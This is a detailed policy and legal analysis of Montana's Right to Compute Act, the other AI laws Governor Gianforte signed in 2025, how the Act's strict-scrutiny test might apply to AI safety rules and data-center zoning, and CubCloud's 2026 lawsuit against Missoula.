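# Greg Gianforte and Montana's Right to Compute Act

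## Gianforte's career, his view of technology regulation, and the other AI laws he signed

Greg Gianforte is the Republican governor of Montana and a former software entrepreneur. In April 2025 he signed the Right to Compute Act (Senate Bill 212), the first US state law to require strong justification for government limits on owning and using computing resources, including those that run artificial intelligence. Republican Senator Daniel Zolnikov introduced the bill. State legislatures had begun 2025 with high hopes for AI safety and consumer-protection laws. *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), by the legislative tracking firm MultiState, reports that this push was slowing by April and that a small movement wanted to protect computing from regulation instead.

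The Act is a little at odds with some of the other laws Gianforte has signed. Two years earlier, he had tried to ban TikTok statewide, and within a month of signing the Act, he signed six laws that each restricted AI or related technologies in some way.

### From RightNow to the governor's office

Gianforte and his wife Susan founded RightNow Technologies in 1997 at their home in Bozeman, Montana. It grew into the town's largest commercial employer, with more than 500 jobs, according to his official biography, the Montana Governor's Office's *Meet Governor Greg Gianforte*. RightNow sold customer-service software that clients used over the internet instead of installing it on their own servers, an arrangement now called cloud computing. Larry Ellison, the head of Oracle, called the idea "gibberish" in 2008. Oracle bought RightNow three years later, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Oracle buys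 cloud computing firm* (2011) gave Gianforte some of the credit for changing Ellison's mind.

Accounts differ on how much Oracle paid for RightNow. *KofP prodigy in $1.5B Oracle cloud software deal*, in The Philadelphia Inquirer, reported that Oracle agreed in October 2011 to pay $1.5 billion, or $43 a share, and that Gianforte held 20 percent of the company. Davis (2015), in *How One Deal Transformed Bozeman Into a Startup City With Global Aspirations*, gave the price as $1.8 billion and dated the deal to 2012. The two accounts are probably compatible, because Oracle completed the purchase in January 2012 and its $1.5 billion figure was net of RightNow's cash and debt. Either way, Gianforte's share was worth roughly $300 million or more.

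Gianforte lost his first race for governor in 2016. He won Montana's only US House seat in a special election in May 2017 and held it until he became governor in January 2021. Voters re-elected him in November 2024.

Montana's legislature holds a regular session only once every two years, so the governor deals with new laws in bursts. The 2025 session ran from January 6 to April 30, according to the Montana Legislative Services Division's *Montana Legislative Review* (2025). The governor can sign a bill, veto it, or send it back with amendments for the legislature to vote on. If he does nothing for ten days, it becomes law without his signature.

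Under the doctrine of preemption, a federal law can override a conflicting state law, and a state law can override a conflicting city or county law. Gianforte experienced this directly with TikTok.

### How light is the touch?

Gianforte generally argues for less regulation. His first executive order, in January 2021, set up a task force on "red tape relief" to look for state rules to cut or simplify. According to his biography, his years in business guide his work in office, where he aims to create jobs and opportunity. He built his business career on what Davis describes as a theory that the internet let a person build a successful company anywhere.

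MultiState uses "light touch," a phrase from the debate over AI bills, to describe the people who backed a right to compute. The phrase fits Gianforte's campaigning against red tape much better than it fits what he did about TikTok, the video app then owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

In December 2022 Gianforte barred TikTok from state government devices. In May 2023 he signed Senate Bill 419, which made Montana the first state to ban the app outright. The law set penalties of $10,000 a day for each violation for TikTok and the app stores that offered it, but none for users. He said the ban was meant to protect Montanans' personal data from the Chinese Communist Party.

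The ban was due to take effect on January 1, 2024, but on November 30, 2023, federal district judge Donald Molloy blocked it with a preliminary injunction, which suspends a law while the case against it continues. Molloy concluded that the ban probably violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He also concluded that it was probably preempted, because foreign affairs belong to the federal government and Congress had already created a process for reviewing the national-security risks of foreign-owned companies. The state appealed.

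A law that takes a popular product off every phone in the state is among the heaviest forms of regulation, and this one targeted a technology company offering a service to willing users. The ban could be defended as a security measure, separate from Gianforte's views on regulating business. That defense has some merit, since he has not proposed to ban any American social media company. He seems to set aside his dislike of rules when he sees a foreign adversary behind the product.

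Children may be another exception. On September 1, 2026, his office issued a release about a meeting in Billings with students, parents and educators, who discussed the harms of social media to minors and possible safeguards and legislation. The Missoulian ran the release as *Gov. Gianforte outlines priorities to protect kids on social media*. The Montana Legislature could not take up any such bill before January 2027 unless it held a special session. Its joint resolution *HJ 4* had also called for a study of AI's benefits and risks, with all work to finish before September 15, 2026.

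### The AI laws of 2025

MultiState counted 48 AI-related bills introduced in Montana's 2025 legislative session. By late April, two had become law, six had passed both chambers and awaited Gianforte's decision, and two had passed one chamber.

Besides the Act, Gianforte signed six laws from that session that bear on AI. Most of the signing dates come from Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025), a newsroom's database of bills and votes, or from Plural Policy's *SB 163* (2025), part of a site that republishes legislative records. The date for HB 514 comes from a weaker source, *Montana Deepfake Laws*, on the legal-information website Recording Law.

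| Bill | Subject | Signed in 2025 | Source for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 163 | Data from the brain and nerves | May 1 | Plural Policy |
| HB 178 | Use of AI by state and local government | May 5 | Montana Free Press |
| SB 25 | Deepfakes in elections | May 8 | Montana Free Press |
| SB 413 | Sexually explicit deepfakes | May 12 | Montana Free Press |
| HB 513 | Copies of a person's voice or likeness | May 13 | Montana Free Press |
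| HB 514 | Intimate images, real or fabricated | May 13 | Recording Law |

Sources disagree about whether Gianforte signed SB 163. Cooley's *Montana on the Brain* (2025), a law firm's note, says the bill became law on May 2 because the governor had not acted on it within ten days. The legislative record shows that the bill reached him on April 22 and that he signed it on May 1, a day before the deadline. LexisNexis' *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam* also says he signed it in May. The dated record is the better evidence, and Cooley may have just counted ten days from April 22.

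**Government use.** The Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025) restricts how state officers and state and local government bodies use AI. They may not use it to manipulate people's thoughts or behavior by deceptive or coercive means, or for any "malicious purpose", which the bill does not define. They may not use it to classify people in ways that lead to unlawful discrimination or to a disparate impact, meaning a worse outcome for one group even if nobody intended it. They also may not use it for surveillance of public spaces, except to find a missing, endangered or wanted person or where existing state law on facial surveillance allows it.

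HB 178 also requires agencies to label AI-written material that they publish without review by a trained official, and to disclose when a public-facing system, such as a chatbot, uses AI. Police are exempt where disclosure might endanger someone or compromise an investigation. If an AI system produces a decision or recommendation that could affect a person's rights or duties, an official who is trained in such systems and can reject the result must review it.

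Murphy, in *Legislature dives into government use of AI*, reported that HB 178 drew criticism for being too broad at a hearing where one witness supported it and one opposed it. Committees in both chambers then amended it, and the Senate passed it 50 to 0. The final text includes no penalty, so a person wronged by an agency that ignored the law would have to find a remedy in some other law.

**Elections.** The Montana Legislature's *SB 25* (2025) is much stricter. In the 60 days before voting starts, those it covers may not pay for or sponsor an election message that they know, or should know, is a deepfake of a candidate or party on the ballot. The bill defines a deepfake as fabricated or altered media that shows something that never happened or leaves a fundamentally false impression, and that is intended to injure a reputation or deceive a voter. The ban does not apply if the message carries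 a prescribed disclosure that AI has significantly edited it. The disclosure must be in bold type of at least 12 points in print, take up at least 4 percent of the picture height on video, and last at least eight seconds in audio.

A candidate can sue to stop the deepfake and recover legal costs, actual damages and up to $10,000 in punitive damages, but must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. Complaints can also go to the state's commissioner of political practices. If the commissioner upholds a complaint, the violator faces civil penalties. A second such finding goes to a prosecutor as a misdemeanor, and a third as a felony, which carries up to two years in prison and a $5,000 fine.

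The scope of SB 25 is uncertain. O'Connor, chief legal counsel of the state's labor department, notes in the slides *Artificial Intelligence Update* that a strict reading of the definitions covers misleading edits made without AI. But the ban applies to persons and groups "working in an official election capacity", a phrase the bill does not define, and a court might well decide that this excludes a private citizen using an image generator. The bill also exempts satire, parody, and internet services that carry other people's content.

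**Sexual images.** Two of the laws overlap here. The Montana Legislature's *SB 413* (2025) created a crime that covers only synthetic images. It applies to anyone who discloses an explicit deepfake of a recognizable person and knows or should know that the person depicted did not consent and that disclosure would cause them substantial distress. Disclosing one with intent to harass or injure is also a crime, as is a threat to disclose one for money. A first offense carries up to a year in county jail and a $1,000 fine, and a repeat offense carries up to five years in prison and a $10,000 fine. If the person depicted is under 18, the maximum prison term is ten years.

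The Montana Legislature's *HB 514* (2025) instead expanded the existing offense of violating privacy in communications to cover "digitally fabricated" intimate images as well as real ones. The prosecutor must show a purpose to threaten, harass or injure, or to get money, so HB 514 is the narrower of the two laws when someone shares a deepfake as a joke. Its top penalty for repeat offenders carries the same five years but a larger fine, up to $25,000. The Montana Legislature's *HB 82* (2025) adds computer-generated material to the existing crime of possessing child sexual abuse images. It applies even if the child is AI-generated, provided that an ordinary viewer would take the image for a real minor.

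**Neural data.** The Montana Legislature's *SB 163* (2025) is only indirectly an AI law. It covers devices that record or alter nervous system activity, and in its preamble legislators worry that companies will learn to decode more from these recordings than the wearer meant to share. The bill added "neurotechnology data" to Montana's genetic privacy act. A company must get express consent before it collects or sells the data and must delete it on request. It may not share the data with an employer or insurer without consent, and the government needs a warrant or an investigative subpoena to search a consumer database unless the consumer has waived the right to privacy. The bill also forbids storing the data in any country that the US government sanctions or designates as a foreign adversary, out of the same fear about data that lay behind the TikTok ban.

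The drafting of SB 163 may have left a large gap. Its consumer duties fall on an "entity", which is still defined to cover only businesses that sell genetic tests or handle genetic data. A firm that sells brain-reading headbands but does nothing with genetic data could argue that these duties don't apply to it. SB 163 also adds no penalty of its own.

**Voice and likeness.** Montana's *HB 513* (2025), in force since January 1, 2026, gives every resident a property right in their name, voice and visual likeness, which heirs keep for 20 years after the resident's death. Anyone who knowingly publishes an unauthorized, highly realistic digital copy of a person for commercial use owes that person actual damages plus any profits. To establish those profits, the victim has to prove only gross revenue, and the violator must prove which expenses to subtract. A publisher who reasonably believed that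 the material did not qualify does not owe actual damages, though O'Connor points out that this defense does not mention profits. News, commentary and parody are exempt to the extent that the federal and state constitutions protect them.

HB 513 also comes closest of the six laws to imposing a duty on AI developers. It makes a person liable for offering the public a tool whose primary purpose is to produce unauthorized copies. Liability applies only if the maker has "actual and specific knowledge" of that purpose and the copies are for commercial use and depict one particular, identified individual. The law would cover a program built to imitate a single country singer, but not a general image or voice generator, even if its users imitate many singers with it.

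The other requirements in the six laws apply to government agencies, people who make or spread harmful fakes, and companies that hold sensitive data. None of the six laws requires the builder of an AI model to test it, report on it or limit what it can do. SB 25, SB 413 and HB 514 also shield online services from most liability for what their users post.

The six bills were not Gianforte's own program. Democrats sponsored four of them (SB 25, SB 413, HB 513 and HB 514) in a legislature with Republican majorities in both chambers, and a signature shows only that a governor was willing to accept a bill. He was somewhat more involved in HB 513. Plural Policy's *HB 513* (2025) records that the Senate adopted amendments he had proposed on April 30, two weeks before he signed the bill.

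Other states also passed laws on these subjects. State legislators introduced 301 deepfake bills in 2025, and 68 became law, most of them on sexual deepfakes, according to MultiState's *Deepfake Legislation in 2025 Dominates State AI Bills Signed into Law*. Laws on digital copies of a person were rarer. Besides Montana, only Arkansas, Pennsylvania and Utah enacted one that year.

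## What the Right to Compute Act says and how its legal test works

The Right to Compute Act mainly restricts government, while most of the other AI laws Gianforte signed in 2025 restrict what people and companies do. It requires state and local bodies in Montana to meet a demanding legal test before they limit what people do with their computers. The Act also places one modest duty on organizations that let AI run critical infrastructure.

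### From draft to signature

Zolnikov had tried the idea on a smaller scale in 2023, when he passed what MultiState describes as the country's first "right-to-mine" law, which protected Bitcoin miners from undue discrimination. The legislature assigned a drafter to the broader bill in September 2024, according to LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025), and Zolnikov introduced it on January 24, 2025.

He presented the bill as a general freedom with exceptions. He told Murphy (2025) that the right to compute was "basically the right to use technology," and he grouped computers with tools such as vehicles and the printing press. In Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, he said the state should "open the door" to AI and then restrict it in narrow, detailed ways. He also wanted to avoid favoring big technology companies over open-source software.

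The Senate passed the bill 50 to 0 on March 1. The House Business and Labor Committee approved it 20 to 0 on March 21, with all eight of its Democrats in favor. A week later the full House passed it 61 to 38. *Senate Bill 212* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025) records that Republicans voted 58 to 0 for it and Democrats 38 to 3 against. LegiScan lists no House amendment, so the text had not changed between the two House votes, and neither record explains why the Democrats turned against it.

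The bill had two hearings, before the Senate's energy and technology committee on January 30 and the House committee on March 13. *Montana lawmakers consider regulations for artificial intelligence* (Desroches, 2025) dates Zolnikov's House testimony to March 19, but both legislative trackers give March 13. The trackers list no witnesses, and Desroches reported only what Zolnikov said, so it is unclear who else spoke for or against the bill. Outside the hearings, its best-known Montana backer was the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank.

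Gianforte signed the Act on April 16, 2025. LegiScan, MultiState, and Olness and Dietrich all give that date. An April 21 press release from the Act's supporters, which Journal of Cyber Policy ran as *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025), gives April 17, probably because the state assigned the law its chapter number that day. BillTrack50's *MT SB212* (2025), a bill-tracking page, lists the bill as passed on April 16 and "Signed/Enacted/Adopted" a day later. The Act took effect on approval, so it has been in force since April 16.

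Gianforte's own reasons for signing are harder to establish. The press release quotes three supporters, and Western Montana News' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* adds a quotation from Zolnikov, but neither quotes the governor. MLex's *Montana Governor Gianforte signs 'Right to Compute' AI bill* (2025) cites an official statement, but its summary only describes the law. Captain Compliance, a software vendor's blog, only paraphrases Gianforte as backing people's right to build and compute on their own property without needless interference, and it is a weak source because it gets the contents of the Act wrong.

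### The test, step by step

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) declares that the property and free-expression rights in Montana's constitution also contain a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. Its operative sentence, codified in Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025), sets a test for government restrictions on that right.

A person who challenges a restriction must first identify a "government action." The term covers laws, ordinances, rules, policies, permits, tests, conditions and administrative practices of state or local bodies. The action must restrict the "common or intended use" of computational resources by their owner or the owner's "invitees." In property law, an invitee is someone the owner allows onto the premises. The Act does not make clear whether the word includes customers who rent computing power over the internet, which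 is how most people use large AI models.

The restriction must also affect someone's ability to privately own or use computational resources. This requirement will rarely be hard to meet, because the definition covers nearly anything that processes, stores or sends information, whether digital or analog. Read literally, that includes a filing cabinet. The examples listed in the definition include hardware, software, algorithms, networks, cryptography and machine learning.

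Next, the person must have a lawful purpose. A court would likely ask whether the purpose was lawful apart from the restriction being challenged. Running a web server would pass, but running a server to commit fraud would not. If the challenged restriction itself could make a purpose unlawful, a city could ban a use of computers and then argue that the Act no longer protected it, which would leave the Act with almost no effect.

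If the challenger gets this far, the government must show that its restriction is "demonstrably necessary" and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. This means the restriction must serve a public interest of the highest order and restrict no more than that interest requires. The Act also requires that less restrictive means be unable to achieve that interest.

This wording borrows from strict scrutiny, though the Act doesn't use that phrase. Strict scrutiny is the most demanding test that US courts apply, and they mostly keep it for laws that burden fundamental rights such as freedom of speech. The government has the burden of proof and, as MultiState notes, finds the test very difficult to satisfy. Ordinary business regulation faces a far easier test, which requires only a rational connection to a legitimate aim. A zoning rule for warehouses gets this easier test, but under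 the Act a similar rule for data centers might have to pass the stricter one.

The Act names four compelling interests:

- making sure that an AI-controlled critical infrastructure facility develops a risk management policy;
- dealing with conduct that deceives or defrauds the public;
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute deepfakes and other harmful synthetic content;
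- preventing or ending common-law nuisances, such as unreasonable noise, that a data center's physical infrastructure creates.

The list is open, so a government can argue for other interests. A government that cites an interest, such as preventing fraud, must still show that its rule is necessary and no broader than the problem requires.

The list's deepfake item covers only people with "actual knowledge" of what they are distributing, but Montana's election deepfake law, SB 25, also reaches sponsors who should have known that a message was a deepfake. To defend that part of SB 25 under the Act, the state would need to argue for an interest not on the list, such as honest elections, which it can do because the list is open. It would have a good chance, and it could also argue that the legislature passed both laws in the same session and plainly meant both to operate.

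### Which restrictions does the test cover?

One clause in the act's operative sentence makes it unclear which restrictions must pass the test. The sentence applies the test to government actions that restrict owning or using computational resources, "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression." The clause may be a declaration by the legislature that every such restriction infringes fundamental rights and must therefore pass the test. Or it may be a condition, in which case a challenger must first prove that the restriction infringes one of those rights.

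The grammar supports reading the clause as a description, because commas set it off and the singular verb "infringes" seems to refer to the whole act of restricting. The findings also apply the test to "any restrictions" on lawful private use, without mentioning infringement.

There is still a reasonable case for reading the clause as a condition. Courts try to give every clause some effect, and a clause that only repeats the legislature's opinion has very little. In the bill's preamble, the legislature complains of government restrictions on computing, "some of which may infringe" constitutional rights. This wording implies that others do not. A city might also use the word "citizens" to argue against a corporation that invokes the Act.

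If the clause is a condition, the Act adds little to the protection Montanans had before 2025, because courts already apply strict scrutiny to laws that burden fundamental rights. If it is a description, an ordinary rule about where servers may go or how much power they may use needs the same kind of justification as a limit on political speech. Given the findings, the description is probably the better reading, but a judge who thought that result extreme could read the clause as a condition instead.

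### The duty on critical infrastructure

The Act's one safety requirement applies when a critical AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. According to MultiState, Montana law already listed 22 categories of such facilities, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks. The Daily Montanan also mentions dams and oil refineries.

The duty falls on the deployer, the organization that uses the AI, not on the company that built it. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), the deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy "after deploying the system." A utility can therefore switch the system on before writing the policy, and the Act sets no deadline for writing it. The Act requires only that the policy "considers" a recognized framework, such as the voluntary guidance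 on AI risk from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. A deployer could therefore read the NIST guidance, reject parts of it for sensible reasons and still comply.

The Act also lists "ISO/IEC 4200" as an option. This is almost certainly a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, and it also appears in the state code. The mistake should matter little, because the Act allows any nationally or internationally recognized framework.

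Deployers can also satisfy the Act with a plan "prepared under federal requirements." The sentence allowing this does not specify that the plan must deal with AI. A power company might claim that its existing plan for grid reliability or cybersecurity is enough, although a court could well insist on one that addresses the risks of the AI system.

The duty covers only critical AI systems, meaning those that make a "consequential decision" or are a substantial factor in one. The Act does not define "consequential decision", a term common in bills against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado's 2024 AI law used it for decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing and insurance. If a court adopted that meaning, the duty would apply to almost nothing, because infrastructure systems do things like balance the load on a power line. A court would have good reason to prefer the everyday meaning,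 under which a decision to cut power to a hospital is clearly consequential.

The duty has many exclusions. It does not apply to AI intended for narrow procedural tasks, for improving work that a human has already completed, for preparing an assessment or for detecting patterns in past decisions. It also does not apply to a list of everyday software that includes antivirus programs, spreadsheets and search engines. Many chatbots are exempt too, because the Act excludes systems that answer questions or generate content in natural language if they have an acceptable use policy that prohibits unlawful content. The Act does not require anyone to show that the policy works.

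These exclusions limit only the infrastructure duty. A chatbot is still a computational resource, so the right to compute protects its owner even though the safety requirement does not apply.

### The missing shutdown requirement

As Zolnikov introduced it, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required much more of deployers, who would have had to be able to take control from the AI and return it to humans. Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that removed this requirement, according to the Senate committee's marked-up copy of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025). The committee approved the amended bill 13 to 0 on February 25.

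| Provision | As introduced | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Return to human control | Possible within a reasonable time | No requirement |
| Risk management policy | Put into effect, reviewed every year and tested, with a plan for running without the AI | Developed after deployment, taking account of recognized guidance |
| AI systems covered | Any that control a critical infrastructure facility | Critical AI systems only |
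| Interests that can justify a restriction | Compelling interests in public health or safety | Any compelling interest in protecting the public |
| Fees | Listed as a government action | Not listed |

The changes in the first three rows made the law easier on companies that use AI, while those in the last two made it easier on governments. Removing the words "in public health or safety" lets a city try to justify a restriction on other grounds, such as consumers' privacy or household electricity bills. Removing the word "fee" makes it easier for a government to argue that a simple charge on computing equipment does not trigger the test, though a charge that someone must pay to get a permit might still count as a "condition."

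The enacted text and the state code do not require a shutdown mechanism, though many accounts report that the Act does. The supporters' press release listed one, along with annual reviews, and quoted the old "public health or safety" test. Western Montana News repeated these claims, and Captain Compliance refers to a "kill switch." Desroches described a return to human control almost a month after the committee had removed that provision. The press release seems to be based on the bill as introduced. Others may have been misled by the bill's short title, which nobody updated. LegiScan, BillTrack50 and the Montana Free Press tracker all still display "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure."

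Suppose a Montana utility lets an AI system reroute electricity after storms by opening and closing switches at its substations. The substations are critical infrastructure, and the utility is the deployer. If the system can choose which neighborhoods lose power, it probably makes consequential decisions, although the utility's lawyers might call switching a narrow procedural task. If they lose that argument, the utility must write a reasonable policy at some point after the system goes live, taking into account NIST's guidance or something similar. It does not have to file the policy with anyone, test it or keep a manual override. The introduced bill would have required the override and the annual test.

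Suppose a state regulator orders the utility to install an override. The order restricts how the utility uses its AI, so the utility could invoke the right to compute. The introduced bill named the ability to shut down an AI system and return a facility to human control as a compelling interest. The amendment replaced this with having a risk management policy, which removed the regulator's easiest argument. Because the list of compelling interests is open, the regulator could still argue for one it doesn't name, but it would have to prove that an override was necessary. It would probably succeed, since few interests are more compelling than keeping the power on.

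### Limits and remedies

The Act is an ordinary statute, so a later legislature can repeal or override it by a normal majority. Although "government actions" include state laws, the Act is therefore likely to have more force against city ordinances and agency rules than against new statutes. Legislators tied the right to the state constitution in their findings, and a challenger could ask a court to adopt that view. But courts decide what the constitution means, and a legislative finding does not bind them.

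The Act also does not bind the federal government. Its definition of a government entity covers only state and local bodies, and a separate section states that the Act does not affect federal law. A federal rule on AI chips or models would apply in Montana as it would elsewhere.

The Act sets no penalty for a government that violates the right or for a deployer that never writes a policy. It puts no agency in charge of enforcement and does not expressly allow anyone to sue.

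Legislators placed the Act in chapter 10 of Title 2 of the state code and directed that the chapter's provisions apply to it. The chapter deals with state agency actions that affect private property and contains a remedy that looks useful at first. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Impact assessment* (1997), a state agency generally must assess how certain actions would affect property before taking them. If the agency skips this step, Montana Code Annotated's *Suit to invalidate state agency action* (2025) lets an affected owner ask a court to declare the action invalid. An owner who wins recovers attorney fees and court costs.

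This remedy will rarely help anyone who relies on the right to compute. Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) limits it to the executive branch of state government, to land, water and other environmental matters, and to real property, which means land and what is attached to it. Computers are generally not real property, and cities are not state agencies. The remedy also applies only when an agency fails to complete the assessment, so an agency that completed it and then imposed a needlessly harsh rule would not be open to this kind of suit. A landowner who wanted to build a data center might be able to use the remedy against a state agency, but could have done so before the Act existed.

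Most challengers would have to use general law instead. They could ask a court to declare a restriction invalid and block it, or raise the Act as a defense when a government tried to enforce the restriction against them.

A city might require a $200 permit to keep more than two servers at home after neighbors complain about fan noise and the fire department worries about overloaded wiring. A resident who runs a community website on four servers might object. The permit rule is a government action by a local body, it restricts the ordinary use of the resident's own equipment, and hosting a website is lawful. If the "infringes" clause is a condition, the resident must also show a burden on property or expression, which is easier for someone hosting a website than for someone mining Bitcoin.

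The city then has to defend its rule. Preventing fires is surely a compelling interest. Noise is less certain, because the Act's nuisance item refers to "datacenter infrastructure" and four machines in a basement may not qualify. The city's bigger problem is tailoring. It could address the complaints by enforcing its electrical code and setting a noise limit at the property line, without requiring a permit from people whose servers are quiet and safely wired, so the permit rule would probably fail. The city might then drop the permit and keep the $200 as an annual charge, which would be harder to challenge now that the definition no longer mentions fees. Because chapter 10's provision for attorney fees does not cover cities, the resident would probably have to pay for the lawsuit even after winning it.

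## Whether the Act blocks AI safety rules and limits on data centers

The Act is unlikely to stop the Montana legislature from passing an AI safety law, because a later statute can override an earlier one. Cities, counties and state agencies cannot override the Act. One company has already used it to sue Missoula over its data center zoning, and the chair of Yellowstone County's commission says the county does not know what powers it has.

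### The dispute over AI safety

Supporters say that the Act bans no regulation and only requires governments to justify it. Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at a free-market think tank, said that a right to compute "reverses the burden of proof" on innovators, in remarks reprinted in the R Street Institute's *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation*. *The Right to Compute*, an essay in the newsletter Appleseed AI, says that judges applying the easier test for ordinary business laws can uphold a law for a reason that no legislator had in mind. Under the Act, it says, lawmakers would have to supply the reasons and the evidence.

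Barkley and Chinault add in *Right to compute explained* that existing law still applies, so fraud committed with AI is still fraud. They work for the Abundance Institute, which promotes new technologies, and want governments to regulate harmful conduct instead of computing power. Tanner Avery of the Frontier Institute argued that requirements on AI developers could stifle startups and open-source models. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that most states were going in the wrong direction "because of fear mongering."

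Regulating only conduct works well for fraud, because courts can punish it and partly repair the harm afterwards. It works less well for the disasters that many AI safety proposals are meant to prevent, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon. Preventing such a disaster is a compelling interest, but the government would also have to show that its rule was necessary, perhaps with evidence about models that nobody has built yet.

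Critics think this burden will deter safety rules. A comment under ohjeez's forum post *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* (2026), which links to a VKTR article, quotes a critic named Wilcox as saying that most oversight could not pass the test. Wilcox also said that safety testing before release, bias audits and transparency requirements would all face legal challenge. Wilcox is more convincing about the lawsuits than about their results, since some of these rules would probably survive. But the threat of a lawsuit can deter a small government from passing a rule, even if the government would eventually win.

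Leslie Zellers of the Local Solutions Support Center, which opposes what it considers abusive state preemption of local laws, objects to the idea of a right to compute. She said in Route Fifty's *More states look to preempt local AI laws, report finds* (2026) that her right to compute ends where the government has "legitimate" reasons to regulate AI, such as protecting minors and protecting older people from scams. Montana's list of compelling interests already covers fraud and some harms to minors, so the two sides disagree less about these examples than it seems. They differ over how strong the government's reasons must be, and a legitimate reason is much easier to show than a compelling one.

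Zellers also suspects that large technology companies are behind these bills, because it is easier for them to deal with a state than with every local government in it. Gizmodo's *Right to compute laws are spreading across the US* likewise reports that critics warn large corporations could benefit most. This is plausible, since a company that can afford years of litigation can benefit more from a demanding legal test than a hobbyist can. But the company that sued Missoula is local and used about a fifth of its building for computing.

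### Three safety rules under the test

How much the Act would block depends on the rule. Suppose a Montana agency required the developers of the most capable models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, as a 2025 California law does. A developer would struggle to show that the Act even covers this rule, because publishing a document does not stop anyone from using a computer. The developer would have a stronger argument if the agency made publication a condition of releasing a model, because the Act's definition of a government action includes the word "condition". Even then, the rule would probably survive, because disclosure is one of the mildest forms of regulation and the rule would apply to only a handful of companies.

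A rule requiring a license to train models above a compute threshold would be much harder to defend. The threshold is an amount of calculation used in training, which regulators treat as a rough sign of what a model can do. The rule would make unlicensed training above the threshold illegal, which is a direct restriction, and the Act's definition lists permits. The agency would have to prove that no milder rule, such as mandatory testing, would be enough. It would also have to justify the threshold itself. Developers keep finding ways to achieve the same abilities with less computation, so a fixed number can cover harmless models and miss dangerous ones. An agency with strong evidence of a catastrophic risk might win, but most rules of this kind would probably fail.

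Supporters often have this kind of rule in mind. Barkley and Chinault imagine a family that needs special approval to run a powerful home server, and they cite SB 1047, an AI safety bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. The comparison is weak because SB 1047 required safety precautions rather than a license and, as Barkley and Chinault concede, its thresholds were meant to reach only the largest developers. They worry that it would have set a precedent for lower thresholds later.

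The James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding computational liberty in America* calls right-to-compute laws a "firewall" and points to the compute thresholds in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Montana's Act would not have blocked that order, because it does not bind the federal government.

The Act would probably allow a rule requiring an off switch for AI that runs a power grid or a water system, and Barkley and Chinault themselves accept human override mechanisms for critical infrastructure. It would probably block a rule requiring one for every AI system, because that rule would also cover spam filters.

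An off-switch rule for large general-purpose models is harder to judge. A company can fairly easily switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but if it has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers. For a company that publishes weights, the rule would amount to a ban on publishing them, and the agency would have to justify it as a ban.

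### Why the legislature can override the Act and a city cannot

The analysis changes if the legislature adopts the rule itself, because the Act is only an ordinary statute. If legislators passed a licensing law in 2027 and a developer challenged it under the Act, a court would normally follow the licensing law, because the two statutes have equal rank and the licensing law is newer and more specific.

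Courts try to reconcile two statutes before deciding that one overrides the other. A careful drafter would therefore write that the new licensing law applies "notwithstanding" the Act. Without that wording, a developer could ask the court to read the licensing law narrowly.

*The Right to Compute* is therefore too optimistic in claiming that the legislature must now do its research before it legislates. Legislators have to meet the Act's standard only until they repeal or change it, unless a court finds the same protection in the state constitution.

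A city cannot exempt itself from the Act because state law outranks its ordinances. If Missoula wrote "notwithstanding the Right to Compute Act" into its zoning code, the phrase would have no effect. A state agency cannot exempt itself either, because it has only the powers that the legislature gives it. It could impose a strict rule with less legal risk if a later law specifically required it to.

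The Act is therefore poorly suited to blocking AI safety regulation. Rules for the most capable models come mainly from state legislatures and the federal government, and the Act does not firmly bind either. City councils don't license AI models, but they do decide where data centers can be built.

### CubCloud's lawsuit against Missoula

Before the dispute began, Missoula's new zoning code already allowed data centers only in heavy industrial districts, and the zoning map had none, according to Fairbanks in *Missoula County Adopts Temporary Moratorium on Data Centers*. Anyone who wanted to build a data center would first have to persuade the planning commission and the city council to rezone the land.

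Missoula's old zoning rules made an exception for computing equipment that took up less than half of a facility. CubCloud AI, a company founded in the city, used about 20 percent of its space for such equipment, according to MATR's *CubCloud AI Challenges Missoula Data Center Zoning Rules* (2026). The city then redefined data centers by how a business uses its equipment instead of by floor area. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center regulations* (Weiss, 2026) reports that city staff called the old exception a "loophole." Weiss dates the change to October 2026. MATR calls it a 2025 amendment, which is probably a mistake, since other coverage also describes the change as recent.

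CubCloud sued the city on November 4, 2026. It is represented by the Goldwater Institute, a conservative group based in Arizona, through the Big Sky Legal Project, whose page is on the Frontier Institute's website. The company argues that the city has no compelling interest in stopping its expansion and that the ordinance is not narrowly tailored. *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* (Fairbanks, 2026) quotes Dave Roland of the Goldwater Institute as saying that the city had targeted data centers as "the wrong type of business." He argued that an ordinance that covers a company like CubCloud cannot be narrowly aimed at noise, light or pollution.

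City Attorney Ryan Sudbury said the city would defend the ordinance if CubCloud served it with the lawsuit, which would require the city to respond. MATR reported that the city had not responded in court as of November 10. Meanwhile, council member Kristen Jordan was preparing to propose a two-year moratorium on data centers in heavy industrial zones.

Roland makes a good point about tailoring. If the city is worried about noise, it can set a noise limit, and if it is worried about the power supply, it can regulate by electricity use. A definition that ignores size will cover some facilities that bother nobody. The city could reply that companies can ask for rezoning, but they would have to rely on a council that has just voted to keep data centers from expanding.

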